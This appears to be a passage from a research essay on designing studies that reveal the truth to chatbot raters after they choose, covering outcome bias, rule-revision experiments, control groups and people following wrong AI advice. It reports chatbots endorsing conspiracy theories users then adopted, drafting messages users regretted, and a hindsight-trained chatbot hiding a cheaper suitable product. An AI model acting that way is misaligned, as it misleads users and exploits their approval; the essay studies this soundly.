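Some of the changes clearly followed from learning a fact. One participant confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy in an email to colleagues, and one of them replied that the policy no longer applied. Another participant raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

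Nobody knows what caused most of the changes. The email was only a sign that something relevant might have happened, and the researchers did not check how the advice had worked out. No group rated again without such an email, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Of the five qualities tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). The questions may also have made people stricter. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them notice the chatbot's habit of agreeing with them. The result for clarity fits this explanation, since the wording of an answer does not change in two days, but some answers may have seemed clear until people tried to follow them.

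### Regret in real conversations

Far more evidence comes from people who were not in an experiment. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation had led someone to hold false beliefs or act against their own values.

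In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, users appeared to have taken an action that did not reflect their values. Typically, the user had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that the chatbot had drafted. Many regretted it immediately, and some felt that the words had not been their own. In 0.048%, or about 720, users had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that the chatbot had endorsed. Some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. Most of these users kept the belief and expressed no regret.

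The contrast comes partly from the method. The classifier used expressions of regret as one sign that an action was bad, so regret was bound to be common in the first group. The figures also don't measure how often people regret following a chatbot's advice, because most people who regret it have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues treat their rates as a probable lower bound.

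The second group still matters for anyone who plans to use outcomes as the ground truth. Some of the people who sent a bad message learned it was a mistake when the recipient answered or blocked them. But most of the people who had adopted a false belief did not learn from events that it was false, and some took everyday incidents as further confirmation. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those where someone had adopted a false belief received more approval than average, while those that led to regretted actions received much less.

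A researcher who waits a month and asks users how the advice worked out will therefore miss the errors that users haven't discovered. Someone who has checked the outcome has to report it, as happened in the shopping experiment.

### Sound advice and bad luck

In the shopping experiment, each product either had the required feature or lacked it before the chat began, so the later disclosure gave raters the correct answer. Most advice is harder to judge by how it turned out, because many outcomes also depend on chance.

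Suppose a user has a job interview in another city and asks how to get there. Response A recommends a train that arrives on time on 90% of days, and response B recommends a coach that arrives on time on 60%. The rater picks A. The researcher then reports that a signal failure stranded the train that morning while the coach arrived on time, and the rater switches to B. The researcher would count the switch as a corrected mistake, even though A was the better advice.

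This would happen fairly often. If delays to the two services are independent, the probability of the misleading case, a late train and a punctual coach, is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. The probability of a punctual train and a late coach is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. So when the two outcomes differ, they favour the worse advice one time in seven.

Psychologists call the rater's error outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result even when the rater knows everything the decision-maker could have known. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a man with a heart condition whose doctor chose a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, twenty students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The bias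 also appeared with simple bets, where hidden medical knowledge could not matter. On a scale from −30 to 30, a man's choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants said the outcome should not count, and even they rated successes higher (1.71 against 0.96). Asking raters to ignore luck is therefore unlikely to be enough.

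Hindsight bias changes how likely the outcome seems to have been. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment by Fischhoff in which people who knew how a story ended estimated how probable that ending would seem to people who did not know it. Their estimates were too high. A rater with this bias would decide that the train had always looked unreliable. If raters write down each response's chance of success when they make their first choice, the researcher can compare those estimates with what the raters later remember.

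Outcomes can still be legitimate evidence. If nobody knows how reliable the train is, one late arrival is a reason to trust it slightly less. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing a card from a deck, where you learn about the deck only if you don't already know what cards are in it.

Just expecting to see an outcome can change what people choose. In *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026) ran seven experiments in which people chose repeatedly between gambles and safer options with stated probabilities. Seeing results made them take more risks without choosing better. In one experiment, participants knew beforehand which rounds would show results. The odds of choosing the gamble roughly doubled in those rounds, and the difference appeared from the first choice, before anyone had seen a result. The researchers attribute the increased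 risk-taking to curiosity when people see only the result of their own choice, and to anticipated regret when they also see the result of the option they rejected.

These were bets, not chatbot ratings, so the size of the effect on raters is unknown. But a rater who expects to learn how the advice turned out might favour bolder advice. Researchers can reduce this risk by collecting every first choice before revealing any outcomes, and by telling participants in advance only that the study has a second part.

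### Showing the range of outcomes

To keep luck from misleading raters, researchers can show them what usually happens. In the interview example, the researcher would report that the train arrived on time on 90 of the last 100 days and the coach on 60. A careful adviser would have wanted these figures beforehand, and they do not depend on which morning the researcher picked. In the theory behind the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues likewise define the value of advice as an average over many possible outcomes, which they estimate by repeated sampling.

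Raters need to see only one outcome when it would have been the same on any other day, as with a television's resolution or a program that always crashes on an empty list. Otherwise the researcher needs a source for the range of possible outcomes. Records can provide this for travel and medical advice, and a program can be run on many inputs. Several people could read a drafted message as if they were the recipient and describe their reactions.

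An AI model can also simulate outcomes, but the simulation should not include the conversation under study, because the chatbot's claims may bias the forecast. Raters should know that the outcomes are simulated. In a check by Liang and colleagues, simulated shoppers took the same actions as people 95% of the time across ten scenarios with a fixed list of products. Predicting how a former partner will react to a message is much harder.

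Raters also need to see the range of available products for both responses. In one of the simulated chats, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot, trained with hindsight feedback, mentioned only a $950 model and called it the only suitable one, although another suitable model cost $770. A customer who learns that the $950 machine has adjustable racks will be satisfied, because the outcome doesn't reveal the cheaper option.

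Finally, the range should include rare but serious outcomes, because an average can hide them. Suppose one treatment helps most patients a little, while another helps them more but seriously harms one in a hundred. Two raters who understand these odds equally well may still choose differently because they accept different levels of risk. A report about one lucky or unlucky patient would hide that difference in values.

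## Asking again without steering the answer

Since the 1960s, economists and psychologists have shown people that their choices between lotteries break a rule of rational choice, and then let them choose again. Estimates of how many of the original choices were mistakes differ between experiments, partly because of how the researchers asked. Reveal studies have the same problem, since a poorly worded reveal can push raters to switch their preference or to keep it.

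### Savage's correction

The idea goes back to a lunch in Paris in May 1952, which Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) describe in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Leonard Savage had come to a symposium to present his theory of rational choice. Maurice Allais, a critic of such theories, asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. The table shows similar gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

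| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. These choices broke a rule of his own theory, the sure-thing principle, under which an outcome that is the same whatever you choose should not affect your choice. In each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. On the other tickets, Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 the same as Gamble 2, so anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should also prefer 3 to 4. Savage thought it over, switched to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original choices.

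He could have made his choices consistent by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 instead. Dietrich and colleagues give the general case of a person who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. To be consistent, the person has to change at least one of these choices, but the inconsistency doesn't show which one was the error. A reveal is simpler because the fact counts against one particular response. But a rater who learns that their chosen response is wrong may decide that accuracy matters less to them than they had thought, and the second question has to allow for that.

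### Arguments can persuade people either way

Savage corrected his choice to fit his own theory, which other people may not accept. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people similar choices, showed each of them an argument for choosing differently, and asked them to choose again. Many still violated the sure-thing principle. Because the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments.

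In the repeat, people who had broken the principle read an argument for following it, and people who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Of the 60 who had broken it, 32 now followed it and 28 still broke it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 now broke it. The total number breaking it therefore hardly changed, from 60 to 61.

If the researchers had used only the argument for the principle, they could have concluded that about half of the violations were mistakes. If they had used only Allais's argument, they could have concluded that more than a third of the consistent choices were mistakes. Of the participants who read the argument for the principle, 53% adopted the choices it supported, compared with 36% of those who read Allais's, so participants were not simply obeying. But everyone read one argument or the other, so nobody knows how many would have changed their choices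 without one.

A reveal should therefore give the fact without arguing how much it matters. It can include "Snake plants need to dry out between waterings" but not "A beginner needs accurate advice above all", which is an argument for response B. Someone could make an equally good argument for the friendliness of response A.

### Letting people choose the rule

An argument from a researcher also carries the researcher's authority. Nielsen and Rehbeck avoided this by holding participants only to rules they had chosen themselves. They studied six rules, including transitivity, with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University.

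The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants saw each rule as a picture in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries, and decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. A random draw at the end of the session picked one decision to pay out. If it picked this one, a participant who had adopted transitivity, and who then chose A over B and B over C, automatically received lottery A instead of choosing between A and C.
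2. Participants made 33 choices between lotteries. The researchers had picked questions on which people in earlier studies often broke the rules.
3. When a participant's choices broke a rule they had adopted, a screen showed the rule and the choices side by side and explained what the rule would have chosen. The participant could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or do nothing.

The payment in the first stage gave participants a reason to adopt only rules they agreed with, because adopting a bad rule could leave them with a lottery they did not want. To check that people weren't agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity was "if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose C over A". Participants adopted about 85% of the sensible rules and about 10% of the opposites.

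Adopting a rule did not make people better at following it. Participants broke the rules they had adopted 30% of the time and the rules they had not adopted 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking raters whether they care about accuracy therefore cannot replace showing them the truth after they have judged, because a rater can sincerely want accurate answers and still choose inaccurate ones.

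Participants responded to the conflicts as follows:

| Response to the conflict | All six rules (468 violations) | Transitivity (41) | Opposite rules (124) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 66% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 5% | 35% |
| Left the conflict standing | 37% | 17% | 33% |
| Did something else | 3% | 12% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a changed lottery choice as the correction of a mistake. By that standard, 47% of all violations were mistakes. They also report the share among only the violations that people resolved, either by changing their lottery choices or by giving up the rule. That share is 47/(47 + 13), or 78% (79% from the unrounded counts, 218 of 277). Both figures are correct, but the higher one excludes the 37% of violations that people left unresolved, so a claim that "about 80% of violations were mistakes" may be based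 only on the resolved ones.

Fatigue probably explains some of the unresolved conflicts. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though that difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where people paid $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule, the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%. People in that version adopted more rules, so they had more conflicts to resolve.

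In a fifth of cases, shown in the last column of the table, people changed their lottery choices to fit a rule that makes no sense. This is a reason for caution about the 47%. Some people apparently revise a choice whenever a screen shows a conflict, which is one reason reveal studies need control groups.

### Which rules people correct themselves by

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the same data one rule at a time. They compared how often participants changed their lotteries to fit each rule with how often they changed them to fit its opposite, accounting for the fact that many violations came from the same people. They found a clear difference for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when C is not on offer.

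This does not show that people broke the other four rules on purpose. One of those rules, consistency, means choosing the same way when the same choice comes up again. Participants corrected 79% of their violations of it, the highest share for any rule. But so few had adopted the opposite rule that there were only seven violations of that rule to compare with.

The result for the more complicated rules is harder to dismiss. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a second experiment online with 500 people and a single rule, independence, which is related to the sure-thing principle. Participants changed their lotteries to fit the rule in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognize a violation of a complicated rule even when they are told about it on screen. If so, a low rate of correction can mean that people didn't follow the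 explanation, and it is weak evidence that they would stand by their choices.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on the independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online. Participants who had broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, against 7% for its opposite. The difference was in the same direction as in the original laboratory experiment, but the rates there were much higher, at 71% and 17% on the same measure. The new experiment used somewhat different lotteries and took only about 15 minutes, and Bayle and colleagues note that online participants tend to be less attentive. Of the online participants, 51% adopted the nonsensical opposite rule, so many were probably clicking through or had not understood it. A reversal rate from supervised raters in an office could differ just as much from one collected online.

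### Why another experiment found mostly intentional violations

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their main analysis covers 237 people in a laboratory in Bonn and four rules, which makes 948 combinations of person and rule. The person never broke the rule in 59% of these, behaved ambiguously in 16%, and clearly broke the rule in the remaining 25%. Herweg and colleagues classified 70% of the clear violations as intentional, because the person did not want the rule at the end and went on breaking it, and the other 30% as mistakes, because the person ended up wanting the rule and changed their choices to fit it.

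Much of the gap comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had adopted a rule and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues also included people who had never wanted the rule. When Herweg and colleagues left those people out, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule.

The table gives the share of clear cases in each experiment in which people rejected the rule instead of correcting their choices, for the four rules that both experiments tested. Dominance is the rule that you should not choose a lottery if the other gives you at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. Branch independence is another rule related to the sure-thing principle.

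| Rule | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, only people who had adopted the rule | Herweg and colleagues, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 7% | 43% | 73% |
| Consistency | 0% | 45% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 63% | 91% |
| Dominance | 42% | 13% | 45% |

Some of these percentages are based on very few cases, such as the 22 violations of branch independence that Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded. Still, the first two columns differ by far more than the choice of whom to count can explain, and for dominance they differ in the other direction. Several other features of the design may have contributed.

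The lotteries gave people different reasons to break the rules. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's questions about dominance offered these two:

- Lottery A: a 10% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $16 and an 85% chance of $19.
- Lottery B: a 5% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $3 and a 90% chance of $19.

Lottery B is better, but someone who compares the amounts line by line sees $16 against $3 and may pick A. Herweg and colleagues liken such questions to optical illusions. Their own questions instead gave people a motive for breaking the rule. In one, the better lottery paid nothing on 20 of the 100 possible numbers where the worse one paid €30, so a person might choose the worse one to avoid regret. Raters' choices can differ in the same way. Someone who overlooked the bad watering advice is like someone misled by the line-by-line comparison, while someone who chose response A because it was friendlier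 had a reason that still holds after the reveal. A reversal rate therefore depends heavily on which comparisons the researcher selects.

The two teams also presented the rules differently. Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed sensible rules with absurd ones, which may have made the sensible ones look better. Herweg and colleagues showed their participants in Bonn only sensible rules, and the participants adopted 61% of them on average. Nielsen and Rehbeck called the rules "rules" and told participants when their choices were inconsistent with one. Herweg and colleagues called them "choice assistants", partly because they worried that German students would feel obliged to obey a rule. They showed participants their own choices and the assistant's, and left them to notice any difference.

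Participants in Bonn reviewed all their choices related to a rule together, whether or not any choice broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw only conflicts, one at a time. People who see their choices together may take a repeated violation for a settled preference and a single one for a slip.

Herweg and colleagues also tested the layout of the lotteries on the screen as a possible cause, by showing another 112 people the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format. Nobody broke dominance, because the better lottery was now obvious, but for the other three rules between 71% and 87% of the clear violations were still intentional. Nobody has varied the wording, the absurd rules or the grouping of choices separately, so it is unclear how much each matters.

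The 78% figure ignores people who did nothing, whereas the Bonn classification counts many of them as having made up their minds. In most of the cases that Herweg and colleagues classified as intentional, the person had not wanted the rule at the start and still did not want it at the end. Some had presumably thought about it and stood by their choices, but others may just have left the screen as it was. A reveal study can reduce this ambiguity by requiring an active answer from everyone and asking for a reason.

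### A script for the session

The script below is for the rater who chose response A in the snake-plant example. Raters make all their first choices before they see any reveal.

1. First choice. "Which response is better, all things considered? Response A / Response B / About equal / Not sure." Then: "How confident are you?", on a five-point scale from "just guessing" to "certain", and "What was your main reason?"
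2. Introduction to the second part. "We will now show you some of the same comparisons again, with additional information. Some people keep their first answer and some change it. Both are useful to us, and your pay is the same either way."
3. Reminder. "You chose Response A." Both responses appear in full, in their original order.
4. Reveal. "Snake plants need to dry out between waterings. Response A recommends watering every day. Response B recommends letting the soil dry out first." A source that the rater can open follows.
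5. Understanding. "According to this information, which response gives correct advice about watering? Response A / Response B / Both / Neither."
6. Belief. "How likely do you think it is that this information is correct?", on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
7. Second choice. "Taking everything into account, which response is better? Response A / Response B / About equal now / Not sure." Then the question about confidence again.
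8. Reason. "What was the main reason for your answer?"

A leading version of the reveal might read, "You chose Response A, but it contains a serious error. Would you like to correct your answer?" Calling the error "serious" prejudges how much it matters, which is what the researcher wants to learn from the rater. "Correct" implies that the first choice was wrong. The question also offers only one alternative, and a rater who says no seems to be defending an error. A reveal can just as easily steer the rater toward keeping the first choice, as in "Response A has a small slip about watering. Are you still happy with your choice?"

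*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) used a more balanced question. Cornell University students saw pairs of their own hypothetical retirement investment choices, in which the same options had appeared in two forms. They chose between "It makes sense to have the same choice in both questions" and "It makes sense to have different choices". They could then keep both choices, change one or switch both. In roughly half the pairs the choices already matched, so being asked again did not imply an error. Among the 237 students who completed two sessions, the revision rate was 46.0% for pairs that did not match and 1.9% for pairs that did.

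Balanced wording does not remove all pressure, and Benjamin and colleagues regard this pressure as the main limitation of any method that explains a rule to people. Reassuringly, though, the students in their study became more consistent over repeated revisions on every rule except one, that a choice should not depend on events that could have happened but did not. If the questions had pushed students towards consistency regardless of content, violations of this rule should have fallen too.

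A reveal can also be too subtle. Some researchers have handed people their old choices and invited changes without mentioning any rule. This avoids steering, but as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, it gives no reason to think the second choice is better informed than the first. The script therefore includes two sentences explaining how the fact applies to each response. Without them, raters would have to reread the advice and work out which response got the fact wrong, and some would not bother.

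The screen should show both responses in full. If it shows only the error, raters will think only about accuracy and won't weigh response A's friendliness and detail. The rater's original choice should come directly from the stored record, because raters may not notice if it is wrong.

The researcher should ask separately whether raters understood the message and whether they believed it, since a rater can understand it perfectly and still think it false. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, participants who scored lower on questions about the instructions were more likely to leave a conflict unresolved. If the same holds for raters, confusion will make some mistakes look like firm preferences. A rater who answers the understanding question wrongly should see the information once more and then continue. The researcher should report the reversal rate both for everyone and for those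 who understood and believed the message, because excluding people can change the result a great deal, as it did in Bonn.

A rater who has just answered the belief question by calling the information "very likely" correct may feel obliged to switch. Asking half of the raters that question after their second choice would show whether the order makes a difference.

The first and second choices need the same four options. If "about equal" appears only the second time, some raters will pick it because it is new, not because they learned anything. This is a problem for studies that return to old labels, since many datasets forced raters to pick a winner. The simplest solution is to ask for a fresh first choice with all four options before the reveal. No option should be preselected. Nielsen and Rehbeck let laboratory participants keep their earlier decisions without any effort, but required an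 active answer from their less attentive online sample.

Only a switch to the other response counts as a reversal. Suppose 300 raters have conflicted labels, and 150 switch, 90 keep their choice, 40 now call the responses equal and 20 are unsure. The reversal rate is 150/300, or 50%. Leaving out the equal and unsure answers would raise it to 150/240, or 62.5%. Those answers are worth reporting separately, because a rater who moves from A to "about equal" has given the fact some weight. Confidence ratings can show smaller changes, such as when a rater keeps A but drops from "certain" to "just guessing".

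Every rater should explain their second choice, whether or not they changed it. If only those who switched, or only those who didn't, had to write a reason, raters could save time by making the other choice. Benjamin and colleagues collected reasons in the students' own words in the first version of their survey and offered a list in the second. A reveal study can do the same, using answers from a pilot to write the list. A list written without a pilot may omit the rater's real reason or suggest a respectable one they had not thought of.

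A researcher might also copy the first stage of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment by asking raters how much accuracy should count in general. The best time to ask is after all the first choices and before any reveal, since asking earlier would make raters look harder for errors. But a rater who has just called accuracy essential will find it awkward to stick with an answer after learning it is wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck dealt with this by letting people give up the rule they had endorsed as easily as they could change their choice. A reveal study should likewise let raters revise what they said about accuracy on the same screen as their second choice.

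### Payment

In the lottery experiments, people had a reason to choose carefully because they might receive the lottery they picked. Chatbot raters have no such incentive, and offering them bonuses based on their answers would distort those answers. A bonus for agreeing with the ground truth would make nearly everyone switch, whatever they valued, while a bonus for consistency would make them keep their first choice. It is safest to pay raters a fixed amount regardless of their answers and tell them that they won't lose pay or future work because of their first choice. Otherwise, raters on online platforms may think the reveal means they failed a quality check.

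A fixed payment gives raters little reason to think hard. Researchers can give them one, without favouring either answer, by letting the choice affect what the rater receives. For example, raters could bring a question of their own. At the end of the session, the researcher would pick one of their comparisons at random and have the model that wrote the preferred response answer the question. This works only if the two responses come from models that differ in accuracy and style. If bad advice could do harm, the researcher should check the answer before handing it over.

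Nielsen and Rehbeck kept both the original and the revised choices in their payment draw, which gave participants a reason to take the original choices seriously. A reveal study that uses a payment draw should also enter the first and second choices separately.

### Timing

Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment had an average of six opportunities to revise, but some had as many as 22. Given the signs of fatigue, about six reveals per session is a sensible starting point for raters. The researcher should randomise the order, so that tiredness does not mainly affect answers about one type of flaw, and compare the reversal rates for the first and last reveals. If raters keep many more of their choices towards the end, the later answers reflect their patience more than their values.

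Researchers should reveal the truth about one pair at a time. Grouping all the medical errors or all the coding errors, as the Bonn experiment grouped choices by rule, encourages raters to apply one general policy to the whole group. That policy may interest a developer writing rating instructions, but a preference label records a judgment of one pair. Reviewing each pair separately also lets raters make exceptions.

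Briefly disabling the answer buttons can discourage people from clicking straight through. Nielsen and Rehbeck made participants wait at least 30 seconds before deciding on each rule. A three-sentence reveal needs a shorter delay, which must be the same for every answer.

Raters who see the reveal a few minutes after their first choice remember why they chose, but may feel committed to what they said. If several weeks pass, they feel less committed, but they have forgotten their reasons and more of them will change their minds for no particular reason. A single session is the better default because raters can still explain their first choice. To find out whether the changes last, the researcher can invite some raters back and show them the same pairs without the added information. Benjamin and colleagues held their second session two to four weeks after the first, and 237 of the 275 students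 they invited took part.

Nobody has measured the effect of wording on its own. A large reveal study could do so with little extra work by randomly assigning raters to either the neutral reveal or the leading version. With 150 conflicted labels in each group and reversal rates near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between groups would be about 11 percentage points, so the study could detect a strong effect of wording but would probably miss a mild one.

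## Controls for changes of mind that the truth did not cause

Even with a neutral script, researchers cannot tell why a rater switched. Some raters would have switched anyway, and others may have guessed what the researcher hoped for or accepted the correction because it sounded authoritative. The reversal rate therefore overstates how many people the truth persuaded. To measure by how much, researchers need control groups that go through the same steps with the truth left out or replaced.

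### Labels that change by themselves

People often disagree with their own earlier preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68.0%). They did so in 73.9% of comparisons where their first preference was strong and 58.6% where it was slight, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

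Random guessing would produce about 50%. If every rater had a favourite in each pair and picked it 80% of the time, you would expect 68% (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), leaving aside answers of "about the same".

Conflicted labels, those that disagree with the truth, can be much less stable than labels overall, because the researcher selects them for being wrong. Suppose raters favour the correct response in all of 1,000 comparisons but pick it only 80% of the time, so that 200 labels are conflicted. If they choose again with no new information, they will switch in 160 of those 200 cases (80%), but in only 160 of the other 800 (20%). A researcher who revealed the truth before the second choice could therefore credit the reveal with changing 80% of the conflicted labels, even if no rater had read it. If raters instead favoured the wrong response in every pair, only 20% of the conflicted labels would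 change. The overall rate of switching is 32% in both cases, so it is a poor guide to the rate for conflicted labels, which researchers have to measure directly.

Many of the 160 switches would still correct mistakes, but asking again was enough to bring them about.

Stability also depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Their ratings were highly consistent when they later saw the same pairs in reverse order, although they agreed only modestly with one another (0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A researcher therefore has to measure how often raters change their minds without seeing the truth on the same comparisons and after the same delay, rather than use a rate from another study.

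### Labels with no preference behind them

Some raters have no preference to return to. Ghafouri and colleagues found one who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a chatbot's stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and a reader could find that answer balanced or evasive. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% reflected no preference and 32% a preference formed on the spot. They had picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages do not describe labels in general.

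Inconsistent ratings don't necessarily cancel out. In a dataset about harmful prompts, the less consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others did. This helps explain why removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. It is still unknown whether removing them produces a better reward model.

Raters with no preference will probably agree with whatever they are told is true. To find them, a researcher can repeat a few pairs before the reveal and report results separately for raters who contradict themselves. Inattentive raters will also contradict themselves, so the repeated pairs can help identify unreliable labels but not the reason they are unreliable.

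### Choice blindness

People also defend choices they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. In Wu's experiment, 50 raters each made 20 comparisons and explained ten of their choices. For four of the ten, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Raters failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One rater picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then was shown the other answer, which says Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

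Nine raters flagged none of their swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some noticed more than they reported at the time. The page also showed only one response, so raters had nothing to compare it with. Wu did not ask them to choose again, so the 91% is not a reversal rate.

The result suggests that raters in a reveal study who defend response A fluently may have come up with their reasons after choosing it. The reminder "You chose Response A" may also by itself make some raters stick with A, so the control groups should see it too.

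### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants sometimes change their behaviour to help confirm what they take to be the researcher's hypothesis, which economists call experimenter demand. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses a modest 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, which would be about 10 percentage points for a reversal rate near 60%. But the effects varied so much that the expected range for a new study ran from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it.

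Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested five survey designs on more than 12,000 people and argue that online survey experiments are robust to demand effects. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in their overview *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

Participants in a typical survey may have little idea what the researcher expects, but a rater who has just read that response A is wrong can easily guess. This may make reveal studies harder to control than most. Nobody has measured how much such guesses change raters' answers in this setting.

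A researcher could measure the effect of experimenter demand with the method from *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018), which creates demand on purpose to see how far it can move the answers. In 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In a reveal study, one extra group would read "We expect most people to change their answer" before the reveal, and another would read "We expect most people to keep their answer". If 65% of the first group and 55% of the second reverse their choices, the rate without any pressure probably lies in between. Demand would then be too weak to explain a 40-point gap between the reveal group and a control group.

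### Following corrections that are wrong

Research on AI advice shows that people often accept false corrections. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025), participants predicted from a student's records whether the student would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI system's suggestion and chose again. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, the 283 participants in the analysis switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong.

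In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice in 34% of cases when it was right and about 20% when it was wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice. It reported how often people's answers matched the AI's, including cases where they might have given the same answer without the advice.

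| Study | Cases counted | Followed correct AI | Followed wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues | AI disagreed with the first choice | 48% | 34% |
| Berger and colleagues | AI disagreed with the first choice | 34% | 20% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, plainer interface | All decisions | 68% | 56% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer interface | All decisions | 77% | 65% |

In every row, people followed correct suggestions only 12 to 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The richer interface made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Written explanations had a similar effect on participants in the student experiment who had no experience with AI. These participants switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. This matters for reveal studies because a reveal is also a written explanation.

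An AI's suggestions can also raise people's accuracy without making them much better at catching its errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was correct, but did not improve significantly where it was wrong.

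People resist wrong suggestions better when they know the subject or can check the claim. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams that had the right answer gave it up for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but did so more than 10% of the time when two AIs gave the same wrong answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 annotators check labels for tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The labels were presented as AI-generated and contained planted errors. Annotators caught 82% of errors visible in the table, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the annotation rules.

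Raters can also notice an error without revising their own judgment. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts scored teaching videos, saw an AI's scores and could then revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, 26 of which they used in the analysis. They warned the experts that the AI could be mistaken, but did not mention the planted errors. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and only 10% of the correct ones. Yet they revised their own ratings about equally often, in 21% of 312 cases after a planted score and 17% of 960 after a correct one. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some of these revisions may have come from practice or a second look, because no group re-rated the videos without seeing the AI's scores.

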